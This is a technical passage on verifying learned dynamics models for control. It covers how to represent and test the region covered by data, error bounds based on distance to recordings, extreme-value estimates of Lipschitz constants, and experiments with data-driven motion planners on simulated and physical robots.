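A trajectory can be inside D at every sampling instant and outside it in between. For example, a weight on a spring might pass through position 0 every half second and swing out to 1.2 on either side. A verifier that samples every half second, as the weight passes through 0, would record only that position.

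Whether this undermines the predictions depends on what the model was trained to predict. If g maps one sampled state directly to the next, its accuracy matters only at the sampled pairs, so the excursion to 1.2 doesn't invalidate the error bound, though the weight could still hit something on the way. If the model predicts the rate of change instead, the computation uses the model at every moment, so the whole path has to stay in D.

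For models of the second kind, the verifier needs a set that contains the path over the entire time step. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard way to find one. Given a set R of starting states, the method searches for a larger set S such that moving from R for up to one time step, at any rate of change that occurs in S, never leads out of S. S then contains every state along the path, so the verifier can test S and the actions against D.

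In a continuous-time relative of the running example, the model gives the rate of change as 0.2x and is accurate to within 0.05 on [−1, 1]. From R = [−0.76, 0.76] with a time step of 1, the smallest symmetric S extends to 1.0125, so the coverage test fails. Two steps of 0.5 pass, with sets that extend to 0.873 and 0.998. The true path stays inside D, but the enclosure for the longer step is too loose to prove it.

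Verifiers for systems with known equations have long used a similar check. Some replace the equations with simpler ones that are accurate only within a small domain. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) describes how they compute the reachable set until it leaves the domain, undo the last step, and construct a new domain around the current set. They can do this because the equations are available everywhere, whereas a new domain for a learned model requires new recordings.

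### Which way to err

An engineer never knows exactly where the model is accurate. Let V now stand for the true region of validity, the set of pairs at which f and g differ by at most ε. The estimate D will differ from V, and whether it is safer for D to be too large or too small depends on how the verifier uses it.

An obligation requires D to lie inside V. Suppose V is [−1, 1]. If the engineer sets D to [−0.9, 0.9], the verifier rejects some trajectories it could have accepted, but every proof it completes is sound. If the engineer sets D to [−1.1, 1.1], the verifier uses the prediction of 1.32 at x = 1.1, where the real next state could be 3.

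When coverage is assumed, D must contain V. The verifier skips everything outside D, so if D is too small, it leaves out states where the model is accurate and could have revealed a failure. With D = [−0.9, 0.9] and an obstacle at 0.95, the verifier would never examine the collision, although the model predicts it correctly. If D is too large, the verifier also examines states where the predictions are unreliable. This can cause false alarms, but the search still includes any real failure inside V.

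Enclosures of reachable sets, such as those in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021), have to overestimate the set. A sound coverage proof must show that this overestimate lies inside an underestimate of the covered region. If either estimate is too loose, the proof can fail even if the real system never leaves V.

An estimate that may include points outside V and also miss points inside it, such as a density level set fitted to samples, is not safe for either use without a correction. An engineer has to shrink it until it lies inside V to use it as an obligation, or enlarge it until it contains V to use it as an assumption.

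## Representing the covered region as a set

A verifier checks coverage by comparing each enclosure with D, so D must be in a form that a computer can store and test. Any shape drawn around the recordings tends to include some areas without data and exclude some with data. The choice of shape also determines whether the comparison takes microseconds or is intractable.

Suppose a vehicle's state is its speed x and its action is its throttle a, both scaled to run from 0 to 2. The recorded pairs (x, a) fill the square [0, 2]² except for its upper right unit square, because nobody combined high speed with high throttle. They form an L with an area of 3. The enclosures compared with this L are also sets of state-action pairs. The verifier computes them by bounding the controller's output over an enclosure of states.

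### Boxes, hulls, ellipsoids and zonotopes

The simplest representation is the bounding box, which stores the smallest and largest recorded value of each variable. The box around the L has an area of 4, a quarter of which contains no data. A single faulty reading can extend the box to that value, however far it is from the rest of the data.

The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains the recordings. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. The hull of the L cuts the empty square along the line x + a = 3 and has an area of 3.5. It is tighter than the box, but it still contains an enclosure running from 0.9 to 1.4 in both variables, even though 64 per cent of that enclosure is in the empty square.

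An ellipsoid is a set of the form

{ z : (z − c)ᵀ P (z − c) ≤ 1 }

Engineers often take the centre c and the matrix P from the mean and covariance of the data, then scale the ellipsoid until it holds all the recordings or a chosen share of them. An ellipsoid suits data that cluster around one operating point but fits data with corners badly. The smallest ellipse around the L has an area of about 5.2, which is larger than the area of the box. The excess volume grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The smallest ellipsoid around a unit cube in 16 dimensions has about 15,000 times the cube's volume.

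A zonotope consists of all points c + Gα, where c is the centre, the columns of G are vectors called generators, and each entry of α lies between −1 and 1. A box is a zonotope whose generators point along the axes. Tilted generators can fit the region more tightly when the action varies with the state. For the noisy controller a = −x from earlier, the band of actions within 0.24 of −x is a zonotope with generators (1, −1) and (0, 0.24). Its area is 0.96, compared with 4.96 for its bounding box. A zonotope is no better than a box for the L, because every zonotope is convex and symmetric about its centre, and no such shape containing the L is smaller than the bounding box.

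### Testing containment in one convex shape

If D is convex and the verifier has its inequalities, containment is easy. The hull of the L has five: x ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, x ≤ 2, a ≤ 2 and x + a ≤ 3. For each one, the verifier maximises the left side over the enclosure (or minimises it, for the lower limits) and compares the result with the limit. If the enclosure is a zonotope and the inequality is hᵀz ≤ b, the maximum has a formula:

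hᵀc + Σⱼ |hᵀgⱼ|

where the gⱼ are the generators. The test is exact, and its cost grows only in proportion to the number of inequalities and generators.

Unfortunately, recordings supply points instead of inequalities. *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete* (Villanueva and Houska, 2026) restates Freund and Orlin's 1985 theorem that deciding whether a set described by inequalities lies in the hull of a list of points is coNP-complete, even if the set is a cube. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. An engineer could convert the points to inequalities first, but *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019) describes this conversion as often impractical beyond two or three dimensions.

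An exact test is still practical for small systems. Because a hull is convex, it contains a box if it contains all the box's corners. A corner lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of recordings, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, and a linear program can search for those weights. The test needs one linear program per corner, each with one unknown weight per recording. That is eight programs for two states and one action, but 65,536 for the quadrotor's 16 dimensions.

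Checking containment can also be hard with ellipsoids. *Containment problems for polytopes and spectrahedra* (2012) proves that even deciding whether a polytope described by inequalities lies in a ball is co-NP-hard. An axis-aligned box is easier, because the verifier can find its farthest corner from the ball's centre one coordinate at a time. For a tilted ellipsoid, the verifier can enclose the box in a second ellipsoid and check whether that lies inside the first, which is tractable but loses some precision.

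Deciding whether one zonotope lies in another is also co-NP-hard, but here a good approximate test exists. Let the enclosure be c + Gα and the covered region d + Hβ. Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear program looks for a matrix Γ and a vector b such that

G = HΓ and d − c = Hb

with the absolute values in each row of Γ and b together summing to at most 1. Every point c + Gα of the enclosure then equals d + H(Γα − b), whose coefficients lie between −1 and 1, so it belongs to the covered region. If the program finds no such Γ and b, the enclosure may still be inside.

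The linear program is rarely much stricter than an exact test. Sadraddini and Tedrake generated over 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions and measured how much more they had to shrink the inner one for the linear program to accept it than for an exact test to do so. The difference was below 1 per cent in nearly 98 per cent of cases and never above 10 per cent. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff later supported these results with a proof of the method's accuracy in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (2024).

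*Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer algorithm that handles any convex outer set, provided a program can test whether a given point lies in it. But the algorithm is randomised and has a small chance of wrongly reporting containment. It also reports containment only in an enlarged copy of the outer set, and the enlargement grows roughly as √(d/log d) in d dimensions. The linear program is the better choice for a safety proof because its only possible error is to reject a set that is in fact contained.

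### Grids, balls and hybrid zonotopes

A union of several pieces can leave out the empty square completely, which none of these convex shapes can do. One way to build such a union is to divide the space into cells and keep those that contain a recording, or several recordings if single readings are unreliable. A grid of unit cells aligned with the L keeps three cells and reproduces the L exactly. If the same grid is shifted by half a cell in each direction, recordings fall in eight cells, with a total area of 8, twice that of the bounding box. Smaller cells reduce the excess area but increase the risk that a cell in the middle of good data is empty.

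On a grid, the verifier can test exactly whether a box lies in D by checking that every cell the box overlaps is occupied. In two dimensions, this takes a few lookups. In 16 dimensions, a box 1.5 cells wide overlaps at least two cells along every axis, so the verifier has to look up at least 65,536 cells and find a recording in each.

The nearness criterion gives a union of balls of radius r, one around each recording, and needs no grid. With dense recordings and r = 0.1, the balls cover the L and a rim around it, with a total area of about 3.83. This is only slightly less than the area of the box, but every point in the rim is within 0.1 of a recording, while the far corner of the box is 1 unit away. Where the recordings are sparse, there are gaps between the balls. Boxes around the recordings behave similarly and are easier to compare with box-shaped enclosures.

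Hybrid zonotopes write a union as a single object. They add two things to a zonotope: linear equations that the coefficients have to satisfy, and extra coefficients that can only be −1 or 1 and work as switches. The L needs two switches, s₁ and s₂:

x = 1 + 0.5s₁ + 0.5α₁, a = 1 + 0.5s₂ + 0.5α₂, s₁ + s₂ + 1 = α₃

The switches select one of four unit squares, and α₁ and α₂ determine the point within that square. If both switches are 1, the equation would require α₃ = 3, but α₃ cannot exceed 1, so the set does not include the upper right square.

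According to *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), a set is a hybrid zonotope if and only if it is a finite union of constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes with linear equations but no binary switches. A hybrid zonotope with n switches can represent a union of up to 2ⁿ constrained zonotopes. The paper uses hybrid zonotopes to represent the reachable sets of feedback loops with neural controllers, and they could also represent a covered region.

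Letting the switches take any value from −1 to 1 turns a hybrid zonotope into a convex set that is much easier to compute with. For the L above, this set is exactly the convex hull, whose area is 3.5. In *Sharp Hybrid Zonotopes*, Glunt, Robbins and colleagues (2025) call a representation sharp when this convex set equals the convex hull, and give a way to convert other representations into sharp ones. Sharpness helps mixed-integer solvers search over the switches, but the search can still take exponential time.

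### Why a union is hard to test

Checking an enclosure's corners is enough to show that it lies inside a convex set, but not that it lies inside a union. For example, a thin zonotope stretching from (0.5, 1.8) to (1.8, 0.5) has both ends in the L but its midpoint, (1.15, 1.15), in the empty square. Checking the enclosure against each piece of the union separately isn't enough either, because it can lie partly in one piece and partly in another.

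Checking that the pieces cover the enclosure remains hard even if all of them are boxes, because a fast test would also decide whether a formula made of clauses such as "p or not q or r" can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem. Each of the formula's n variables corresponds to one axis of an n-dimensional cube, with one half of the axis for true and the other for false. The example clause fails only if p is false, q is true and r is false. Those assignments occupy a box that spans half the cube along three axes and its full width along the rest. The boxes for all the clauses cover the cube if and only if every assignment violates some clause, which means that the formula has no solution.

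The problem is manageable in few dimensions. One exact method computes the volume of the union inside the enclosure and compares it with the volume of the enclosure. *Adaptive Computation of the Klee's Measure in High Dimensions* (2015) reports that the best worst-case running time then known for computing such volumes was proportional to n^(d/2) for n boxes in d dimensions, and that many instances are far easier. For a thousand boxes, n^(d/2) is a million in four dimensions and 10²⁴ in sixteen.

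### Two sufficient tests

An inexact test is enough, provided that it never accepts an uncovered enclosure. The cheapest such test looks for one piece of D that contains the whole enclosure. A box with centre m and half-widths w lies in the ball of radius r around a recording z if

Σᵢ (|mᵢ − zᵢ| + wᵢ)² ≤ r²

Scanning a million recordings in 16 dimensions this way takes a fraction of a second, but the enclosure has to fit inside a single ball. With r = 0.1, a cube can have sides of at most 0.05, and a cube that large fits only if it is centred on a recording.

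Sadraddini and Tedrake express the one-piece test as a mixed-integer program with a binary variable for each piece. If the enclosure is fixed, a loop over the pieces gives the same result. The program is useful when an engineer is still designing the controller, because it can then solve for a centre and generators that make the enclosure fit in one piece.

Larger pieces make the one-piece test succeed more often. Suppose D is an L made of three unit squares. The enclosure [0.4, 1.5] × [0.2, 0.8] lies in D but fits in none of the squares. The L is also the union of two overlapping rectangles, [0, 2] × [0, 1] and [0, 1] × [0, 2]. The first contains the enclosure, and every axis-aligned box in the L fits in at least one of the two. The engineer can get the same guarantee for any union of boxes by listing every box in D that cannot be enlarged without leaving D, though the list can become enormous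 when there are many dimensions.

If no single piece contains the enclosure, the verifier can split the enclosure and test the parts separately. If the centre of a part lies outside D, the enclosure is not covered and the search stops. Otherwise, the part passes if some piece contains it. If none does, the verifier halves the part along its longest side and tests both halves, up to a limit on the number of cuts. The parts are used only for this check, so the verifier can compute the next step from the whole enclosure.

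Repeatedly halving [0.4, 1.5] never produces a cut at exactly 1, so with the three unit squares some part always straddles the border and the procedure reaches its limit. Cutting along the borders of the pieces solves this immediately. Halving also works if the pieces overlap so that every point of the enclosure is strictly inside at least one of them, because enough halving then produces parts that each fit in one piece. The number of parts can be large, since halving every side once in 16 dimensions makes 65,536.

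Unions also complicate erosion. Eroding the three unit squares one at a time by 0.05 removes strips along their shared borders, where there is plenty of data. Verification stays sound but fails more often than it should. To avoid this, the verifier can enlarge the enclosure by 0.05 and check that it lies inside the original union.

### Level sets of polynomials and kernels

Instead of assembling pieces, an engineer can fit one function to the recordings and define D as the region where it stays below a threshold τ. The empirical inverse Christoffel function is a polynomial built for this purpose. Let v(z) be the vector of all products of the variables up to degree m (for one variable and m = 2, these are 1, z and z²). Averaging v(zᵢ)v(zᵢ)ᵀ over the recordings gives a matrix M, and

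C(z) = v(z)ᵀ M⁻¹ v(z)

*Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds a small multiple of the identity to M so that the resulting matrix is always invertible. One version of the method sets τ to the largest value of C over the recordings, so that D contains all of them.

For m = 1 the result is an ellipsoid, and higher degrees can follow gaps and bends. Suppose that a single variable has recordings spread evenly over [−2, −1] and [1, 2]. With m = 1, C is smallest at 0, in the middle of the gap, and D is the whole interval from −2 to 2. With m = 2,

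C(z) ≈ 8.206 − 5.748z² + 1.324z⁴

which is about 8.2 at 0 and 6.4 at the outermost recordings. D then leaves out the middle of the gap, from −0.59 to 0.59, but still includes a strip of 0.41 on either side where there are no data.

Devonport and colleagues prove that, given enough independent samples, D contains at least a chosen share of the distribution, such as 99 per cent, with a chosen confidence. This limits what D omits, but a proof of coverage depends on what D wrongly includes, which the theorem does not limit, since even the whole space would satisfy it.

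A second version of the method replaces the polynomial terms with a kernel k, a measure of similarity between two points. If every point has similarity 1 to itself, the function becomes

C(z) = 1 − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

where k(z) lists the similarities between z and the recordings, K holds those between the recordings themselves, and σ² is a small constant. This equals the variance that a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, would assign to its prediction at z. It is also 1 minus the score in Thorpe and colleagues' support estimator, so both methods produce the same region if they use the same kernel, constant and threshold.

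Kernel regions can follow almost any shape, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of recordings. For a million recordings, K alone would take about eight terabytes, so large datasets require approximations. The polynomial version depends much less on the size of the dataset, but its number of terms grows with dimension, reaching 4,845 for 16 variables and m = 4.

To test containment, a verifier needs an upper bound on C over the whole enclosure. In the example with the gap, bounding each term separately over [1, 2] gives a bound of 23.6, above the threshold of 6.4, although the true maximum equals the threshold. Over [1, 1.2] the same method gives 5.2 and the test passes, so splitting the enclosure helps here too. Neither paper runs such a test. Both estimate reachable sets from simulated trajectories, and Thorpe and colleagues draw theirs by evaluating the function at 10,000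 points, which can miss an uncovered point between them.

### Convex hulls in high dimension

The convex hull of the L includes too much, and in many dimensions a hull can also include too little. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, concluded that above 100 dimensions a new sample almost never falls in the convex hull of the training set. They cite a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball. When the dimension d is large, a new point is almost surely outside the hull if there are many fewer than about 2^(d/2)/d samples, and almost surely inside if there are many more. In 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion samples.

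Most verified systems have far fewer than 100 dimensions, but the share of test points inside the hull starts to fall well below that number. Balestriero and colleagues also tested features that a trained image network computes, using three image collections with 50,000 to a million training images each. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90 to 95 per cent of the test images fell in the hull of the training images. With 20 features the share was 21 to 52 per cent, and with 30 it was at most 14 per cent. The quadrotor's pairs have 16 dimensions, between the first two cases, so a hull could exclude a good part of the data it is supposed to represent.

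The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. Noise-free recordings under a linear controller lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the state, however many motors there are. Under a nonlinear controller they lie on a curved surface, and Balestriero and colleagues found that curvature removes the advantage of low dimension, even for data along a one-dimensional curve.

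They also point out that image classifiers perform well although almost every new image is outside the hull, so being outside it is a poor guide to accuracy. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 test images are not too far outside the hull, with extrapolation of about 27 per cent of its diameter. But the classifiers' accuracy is again only an average, so it doesn't establish how accurate they are on any particular image.

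Both faults can occur together even in two dimensions. Suppose the recorded pairs lie on the curve a = x² for x between −1 and 1. A new pair from the same controller also lies on this curve. Because the curve bends the same way everywhere, the new pair is outside the hull of the recordings unless it exactly repeats one of them. Yet with recordings at both ends, the hull contains (0, 0.9), which is at least 0.8 away from every recording. Distance to the nearest recording correctly ranks the new pair as better covered than (0, 0.9).

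## Bounding model error by distance to the data

A coverage proof needs a bound ε on the model's error at every pair in D, but engineers can measure that error only at recorded pairs. Knuth and colleagues, whose planner keeps a robot inside an eroded D, calculate ε from the distance to the recorded pairs and a limit on how fast the error can change. They call a region with such a bound a trusted domain. The calculation is exact, but the limit on the rate of change is estimated from samples, and most doubts about the method concern that estimate.

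### From recorded errors to a bound on all of D

Write z for a state-action pair (x, a). At a recorded pair zᵢ, the engineer knows both the true next state and the prediction, and therefore the error f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ). A Lipschitz constant L of the error is a number such that, for any two pairs z and z′ in D,

‖(f − g)(z) − (f − g)(z′)‖ ≤ L‖z − z′‖

The error therefore changes by at most L per unit of distance. The triangle inequality then limits it at an unrecorded pair z:

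‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − zᵢ‖ + ‖f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)‖

A single number for all of D has to allow for the worst case of both terms. The dispersion b is the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest recording, and e is the largest error at any recording in D. Together they give

ε = L·b + e

Knuth and colleagues illustrate this with a straight-line model of curved one-dimensional dynamics on the interval [−1, 2]. With L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e = 0.1161, the first term, Lb, is about 0.070 and ε is about 0.186. More recordings would reduce b but could not bring ε below 0.116 without a better model.

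The error bound of 0.05 in the running example could arise in the same way. Recordings every 0.2 from −1 to 1 have a dispersion of 0.1, so L = 0.3 and e = 0.02 give ε = 0.05.

L limits how fast the error f − g changes with distance, and the error can change much more slowly than the dynamics. If the engineer knew only that f and g each change by at most 1.2 per unit of distance, L could be as large as 2.4, and ε would be 0.26. A good model matches the slopes of f as well as its values, so the slopes largely cancel in f − g. Chou and colleagues encourage this by adding a penalty to the training loss for errors that differ sharply between nearby recordings.

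Dispersion is a worst-case measure, so one hole in the data can determine it. Reducing it also takes many more recordings in higher dimensions. Halving the spacing of a grid takes 8 times as many recordings in three dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. A twelve-dimensional grid of nine million recordings has fewer than four points along each axis.

### Certifying a point from one recording

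Knuth and colleagues define D as a union of balls of radius r around the recordings, leaving out recordings where the model's error is unusually large. Every point of D is then within r of a recording, so r can replace b in the formula.

The planner has to check that each planned pair lies in the eroded D. This is hard in general when D is a union of balls, but if r is larger than ε, the planner only needs to find one recording within r − ε of the planned pair.

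Since ε is at most Lr + e, the radius is large enough whenever r > Lr + e. For L below 1, this means

r > e / (1 − L)

If L is 1 or more, no radius satisfies the condition, because Lr + e grows at least as fast as r.

In the running example, r must exceed 0.02/0.7, or about 0.029. With r = 0.1, ε is 0.05 and the test accepts points within 0.05 of a recording. It rejects the midpoint between two neighbouring recordings, which is 0.1 from both, even though the space on either side is covered. With r = 0.2, ε rises to 0.08, but the test accepts points within 0.12 of a recording, which includes every point between the two neighbours.

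This assumes that L is still 0.3 on the larger region. The error may change faster further from the data, so Knuth and colleagues estimate L again each time they enlarge r. They stop when r exceeds ε, or give up if L reaches 1.

### Estimating the steepest slope

The steepest slope between sampled points is at most the smallest valid L, and usually less. Knuth and colleagues extrapolate beyond it with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of pairs of points from D, divide each pair's difference in error by the distance between the two points, and keep the largest result, s. Repeating this for many batches gives a sample of maxima.

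According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the suitably rescaled maxima converge to a limiting distribution as the batches grow, it belongs to one of three families. Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end:

P(s ≤ w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ

The upper end γ is the estimate of L. Knuth and colleagues fit γ, α and β to the maxima and use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the fitted distribution with the observed one. They then add a margin to γ so that the result exceeds the true L with a chosen probability ρ. At ρ = 0.975, the margin is 1.96 standard errors.

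The planner needs three of these constants. Its model has the form g(x, a) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)a. The other two constants bound how fast g₀ and g₁ change, which determines whether the robot can correct a deviation. If the samples for each constant are independent, all three estimates are high enough with probability ρ³, or about 0.93. This probability applies to the estimates, not to individual runs. If all three are high enough, the guarantee holds for every plan and for all time, but a single estimate that is too low can invalidate many plans.

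The technique is common outside motion planning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) applies it to image classifiers, and *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) uses it in a formal method that replaces a continuous system with a finite one. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) treats the constant as critical prior knowledge and recommends estimating it the same way.

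### How the estimate can fail

The theorem applies in the limit of infinitely large batches, so ρ is only asymptotically correct, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge. With finite data, the estimate can miss a steep region. Suppose the error is nearly flat except on a patch that occupies a millionth of D. A thousand uniform samples have a 99.9 per cent chance of missing the patch, and the slopes elsewhere may fit a reverse Weibull distribution perfectly, with γ far below L. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would not detect the problem, because it only checks the fit to the sampled slopes.

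*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the objection more generally. A Lipschitz constant is a supremum over the whole input space, so no one can estimate an upper bound on it without sampling every input. The paper constructs a lower confidence bound instead. Extreme value theory avoids this problem only by assuming a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. Goodfellow made a similar criticism in classifier verification in 2018. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) summarises it as a soundness problem, because the method gives a statistical approximation of a bound.

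Even the choice of family is an assumption. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* infers that the maxima follow the reverse Weibull family because the slopes are bounded. But if the probability of a bounded distribution falls off very quickly near its upper end, its maxima can follow the Gumbel family instead.

*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) does give a result for finite samples. In the worst case it considers, the probability that n uniform samples in d dimensions miss the steepest slope by more than δ is at most

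3 exp(−ncδ^(2d−1))

where c depends on d. To keep this bound the same while halving δ, an engineer needs 128 times as many samples in four dimensions and about eight million times as many in twelve.

The samples must also be independent, but each state in a robot's trajectory depends on the one before. For one experiment, Knuth and colleagues recorded a robot arm following expert trajectories, added random perturbations, and used 275 samples to estimate L. These samples seem to come from the same collection as the training data, which makes their independence doubtful. They also form only 137 pairs with no point in common, too few to fill many large batches without reusing points.

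*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* describes drawing every batch from one fixed dataset. As the batches grow, their maxima then approach the steepest slope in that dataset, which may be well below L. Reaching the theorem's limit would require new data for every batch.

### Experiments with fully actuated robots

Knuth and colleagues' planner works only for robots with at least as many controls as states. To correct a deviation in one step, the robot needs an action a that makes g₀(x) + g₁(x)a equal the next planned state, and generally no such action exists when there are fewer controls than states. A robot arm with a velocity command for each joint meets the requirement, but a car has too few controls.

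They tested the planner in simulation on a two-dimensional system with an L-shaped region of data, a quadrotor with six states and six controls, and a seven-joint Kuka arm. In the table, error is the distance between the planned and actual states. The last column gives the largest error in each run, averaged over runs, for a planner that ignored D and did not check whether corrections were possible.

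| System | Training samples | Samples for estimating L | Bound ε | Worst error of full planner | Average largest error, ignoring D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D system | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 8.7 |
| Quadrotor | 9 million | 1 million | 0.134 | 0.008 | 10.6 |
| Arm, no obstacles | 2,475 | 275 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.09 |
| Arm, with obstacles | 15,266 | 1,696 | 0.111 | 0.107 | not reported |

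The quadrotor's worst error is 0.011 in the paper's text but 0.008 in its table; the figure above is from the table. With either value, the bound is at least twelve times the worst error. For the arm among obstacles, the worst error was 96 per cent of the bound, so a slightly lower estimate of L could have made the bound false.

Knuth and colleagues gave the comparison planner an advantage by also training a model for it on all the samples, including those reserved for estimating L, and counting the better of its two results. It still failed, and on the quadrotor, feedback corrections raised its average error from 4.3 to 10.6. The corrections relied on the same model, in a region where that model was wrong.

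Without feedback, robots on the 2D system drifted out of D even though their plans stayed inside it, and they ended up with an average error of 12.8.

Planning was faster with the search restricted to D for the 2D system (4.5 seconds instead of 17) and the quadrotor (100 seconds instead of 15 minutes), but slower for the arm (1.6 seconds instead of 0.2).

The quadrotor completed 500 obstacle-avoidance plans without a collision, and the arm completed 20. For the arm, the planner checked only random configurations near each planned one, which does not prove that the arm would avoid collisions. These runs are also weak evidence for the claimed probability of 0.93, because all the runs on one dataset share one set of estimates, so the experiments test the estimation procedure only four times.

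### Fewer controls than states

Chou and colleagues extend the approach to robots that cannot correct every deviation in one step. They train a contracting controller, which shrinks the distance between the actual and planned trajectories at rate λ if the model is exact. They work in continuous time, so f and g here give the state's rate of change.

Instead of one ε for all of D, they use a bound that varies from point to point:

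‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ minᵢ { L‖z − zᵢ‖ + eᵢ }

where eᵢ is the error at recording i. At an accurate recording, the bound is only the error measured there, so the planner can find longer or safer paths by staying close to good data.

The size of a deviation depends on the model error, which in turn may grow as the robot moves away from the plan and the data. Let d be the current deviation, m the error bound at the planned pair, and δ the amount by which the controller changes the action per unit of deviation. With ordinary distances, d grows at a rate of at most

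−λd + m + L(1 + δ)d

If λ is greater than L(1 + δ), a robot that starts on the plan never deviates from it by more than m / (λ − L(1 + δ)). Otherwise, the bound on the deviation grows throughout the plan.

Chou and colleagues measure distance with a learned metric, which multiplies L(1 + δ) by another factor. For their quadrotor they report λ = 0.09, L = 0.007 and δ = 1.96, and their other constants make this factor about 7.3. The product is 0.15, which is larger than λ. The bound is still valid, but it grows with time, which limits how long a plan can be.

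Choosing r is also a compromise. If r is too small, D splits into disconnected pieces, but if it is too large, L grows and the controller may no longer contract everywhere. Chou and colleagues start with the smallest r that connects the recordings and increase it as long as the controller still passes the contraction test.

The method relies on five estimated constants, each valid with probability 0.975, so all five hold with probability about 0.88. Only L requires new recordings of the robot. The other four depend only on the learned networks, so software that bounds neural networks could in principle replace their statistical estimates. Chou and colleagues did not use such software because it did not scale well enough.

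The experiments used a simulated car with four states, a planar quadrotor with six, and a ten-link rope with 22, each with two controls. The training sets had 50,000, 245,000 and 41,000 points, respectively. The table shows in how many runs the system deviated from its plan by more than the planner's own bound.

| Error bound | Planner stays in D | Car (50 runs) | Quadrotor (65 runs) | Rope (10 runs) |
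|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to data | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error | yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any run | 6 |
| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Distance to data | no | 43 | 65 | 9 |

Using the largest training error as the bound at every point was too cautious for the quadrotor, where it made planning impossible. It was also unsafe, because the error between recorded points can exceed the error at any of them, and on the rope this bound failed in six runs. The distance bound also failed when the planner left D, because the estimate of L applied only inside D.

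The rope's training data came from three demonstrations and random perturbations around them, so it covers only a tiny part of a 22-dimensional space. The planner succeeded by staying near this data. It had no violations in ten runs, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

A verifier could apply the same bound to a whole enclosure. For an enclosure of radius s around a centre z, the error is at most the minimum over i of L(‖z − zᵢ‖ + s) + eᵢ, provided the enclosure lies in D. The experiments tested only planned paths, so it is unclear how tight the bound would be for the enclosures of a fixed neural controller.

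### Noise in the dynamics

Both planners assume that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. With noise, two recordings of the same state and action can have different next states, which makes the slope between them infinite. If two state-action pairs are 0.0001 apart, a 0.01 difference in noise gives a slope of 100.

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) found in *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* that the sampled maxima for all three of their robots fitted the Fréchet family. That family has no upper bound, so the estimate of L was infinite and planning was impossible.

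Their solution replaces slopes with a second network, w(x, a), trained to predict how large the difference between the model and the noisy system can be. They then use extreme value theory to estimate φ, the maximum over D of the amount by which the real difference exceeds w. The error bound becomes w(x, a) + φ, so distance to the data defines D but no longer appears in the bound.

The method was tested on physical robots as well as in simulation. A small CrazyFlie quadrotor, with a model fitted to 5,700 data points, flew 20 plans three times each, and its average deviation from the plan was at most 0.121 in every flight. When the planner ignored D and the error bound, every flight ended early because the drone strayed more than 0.2 from its plan in some direction. A wheeled Jackal robot completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision. When the planner checked only the planned path against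 the barrels, without a margin for deviations, 40 per cent of runs ended in a collision.

The method still requires bounded noise and independent samples. The CrazyFlie experiment used only some of the points from each trajectory to make the samples approximately independent. Five constants, each at 99 per cent confidence, give an overall confidence of about 95 per cent, which again holds only asymptotically.

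*Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (D'Silva and Tsukamoto, 2026) avoids both the bounded-noise assumption and the asymptotic argument. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a bound from the ranked errors of a finite set of test runs. However, it assumes that f is known, so the method covers random disturbances but does not bound a learned model's error away from its data.

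### Gaussian-process bounds

The kernel function C from the previous section is the variance of a Gaussian process's prediction μ(z). Its square root, the standard deviation σ(z), is small near the recordings and larger away from them. With a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the recordings are but not on the measured next states, so it measures coverage.

Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, build on a theorem that turns σ into an error bound. For each component of the next state, with probability at least 1 − δ,

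|μ(z) − f(z)| ≤ βσ(z)

at every z in a bounded region. Here δ is the allowed probability of failure, and

β = B + R√(2(Γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the measurement noise, and Γ is an upper bound on how much information the recordings can contain about f. B is an upper bound on the norm of f, which is large if f varies quickly relative to the kernel. An engineer can define D as the set where βσ is at most ε.

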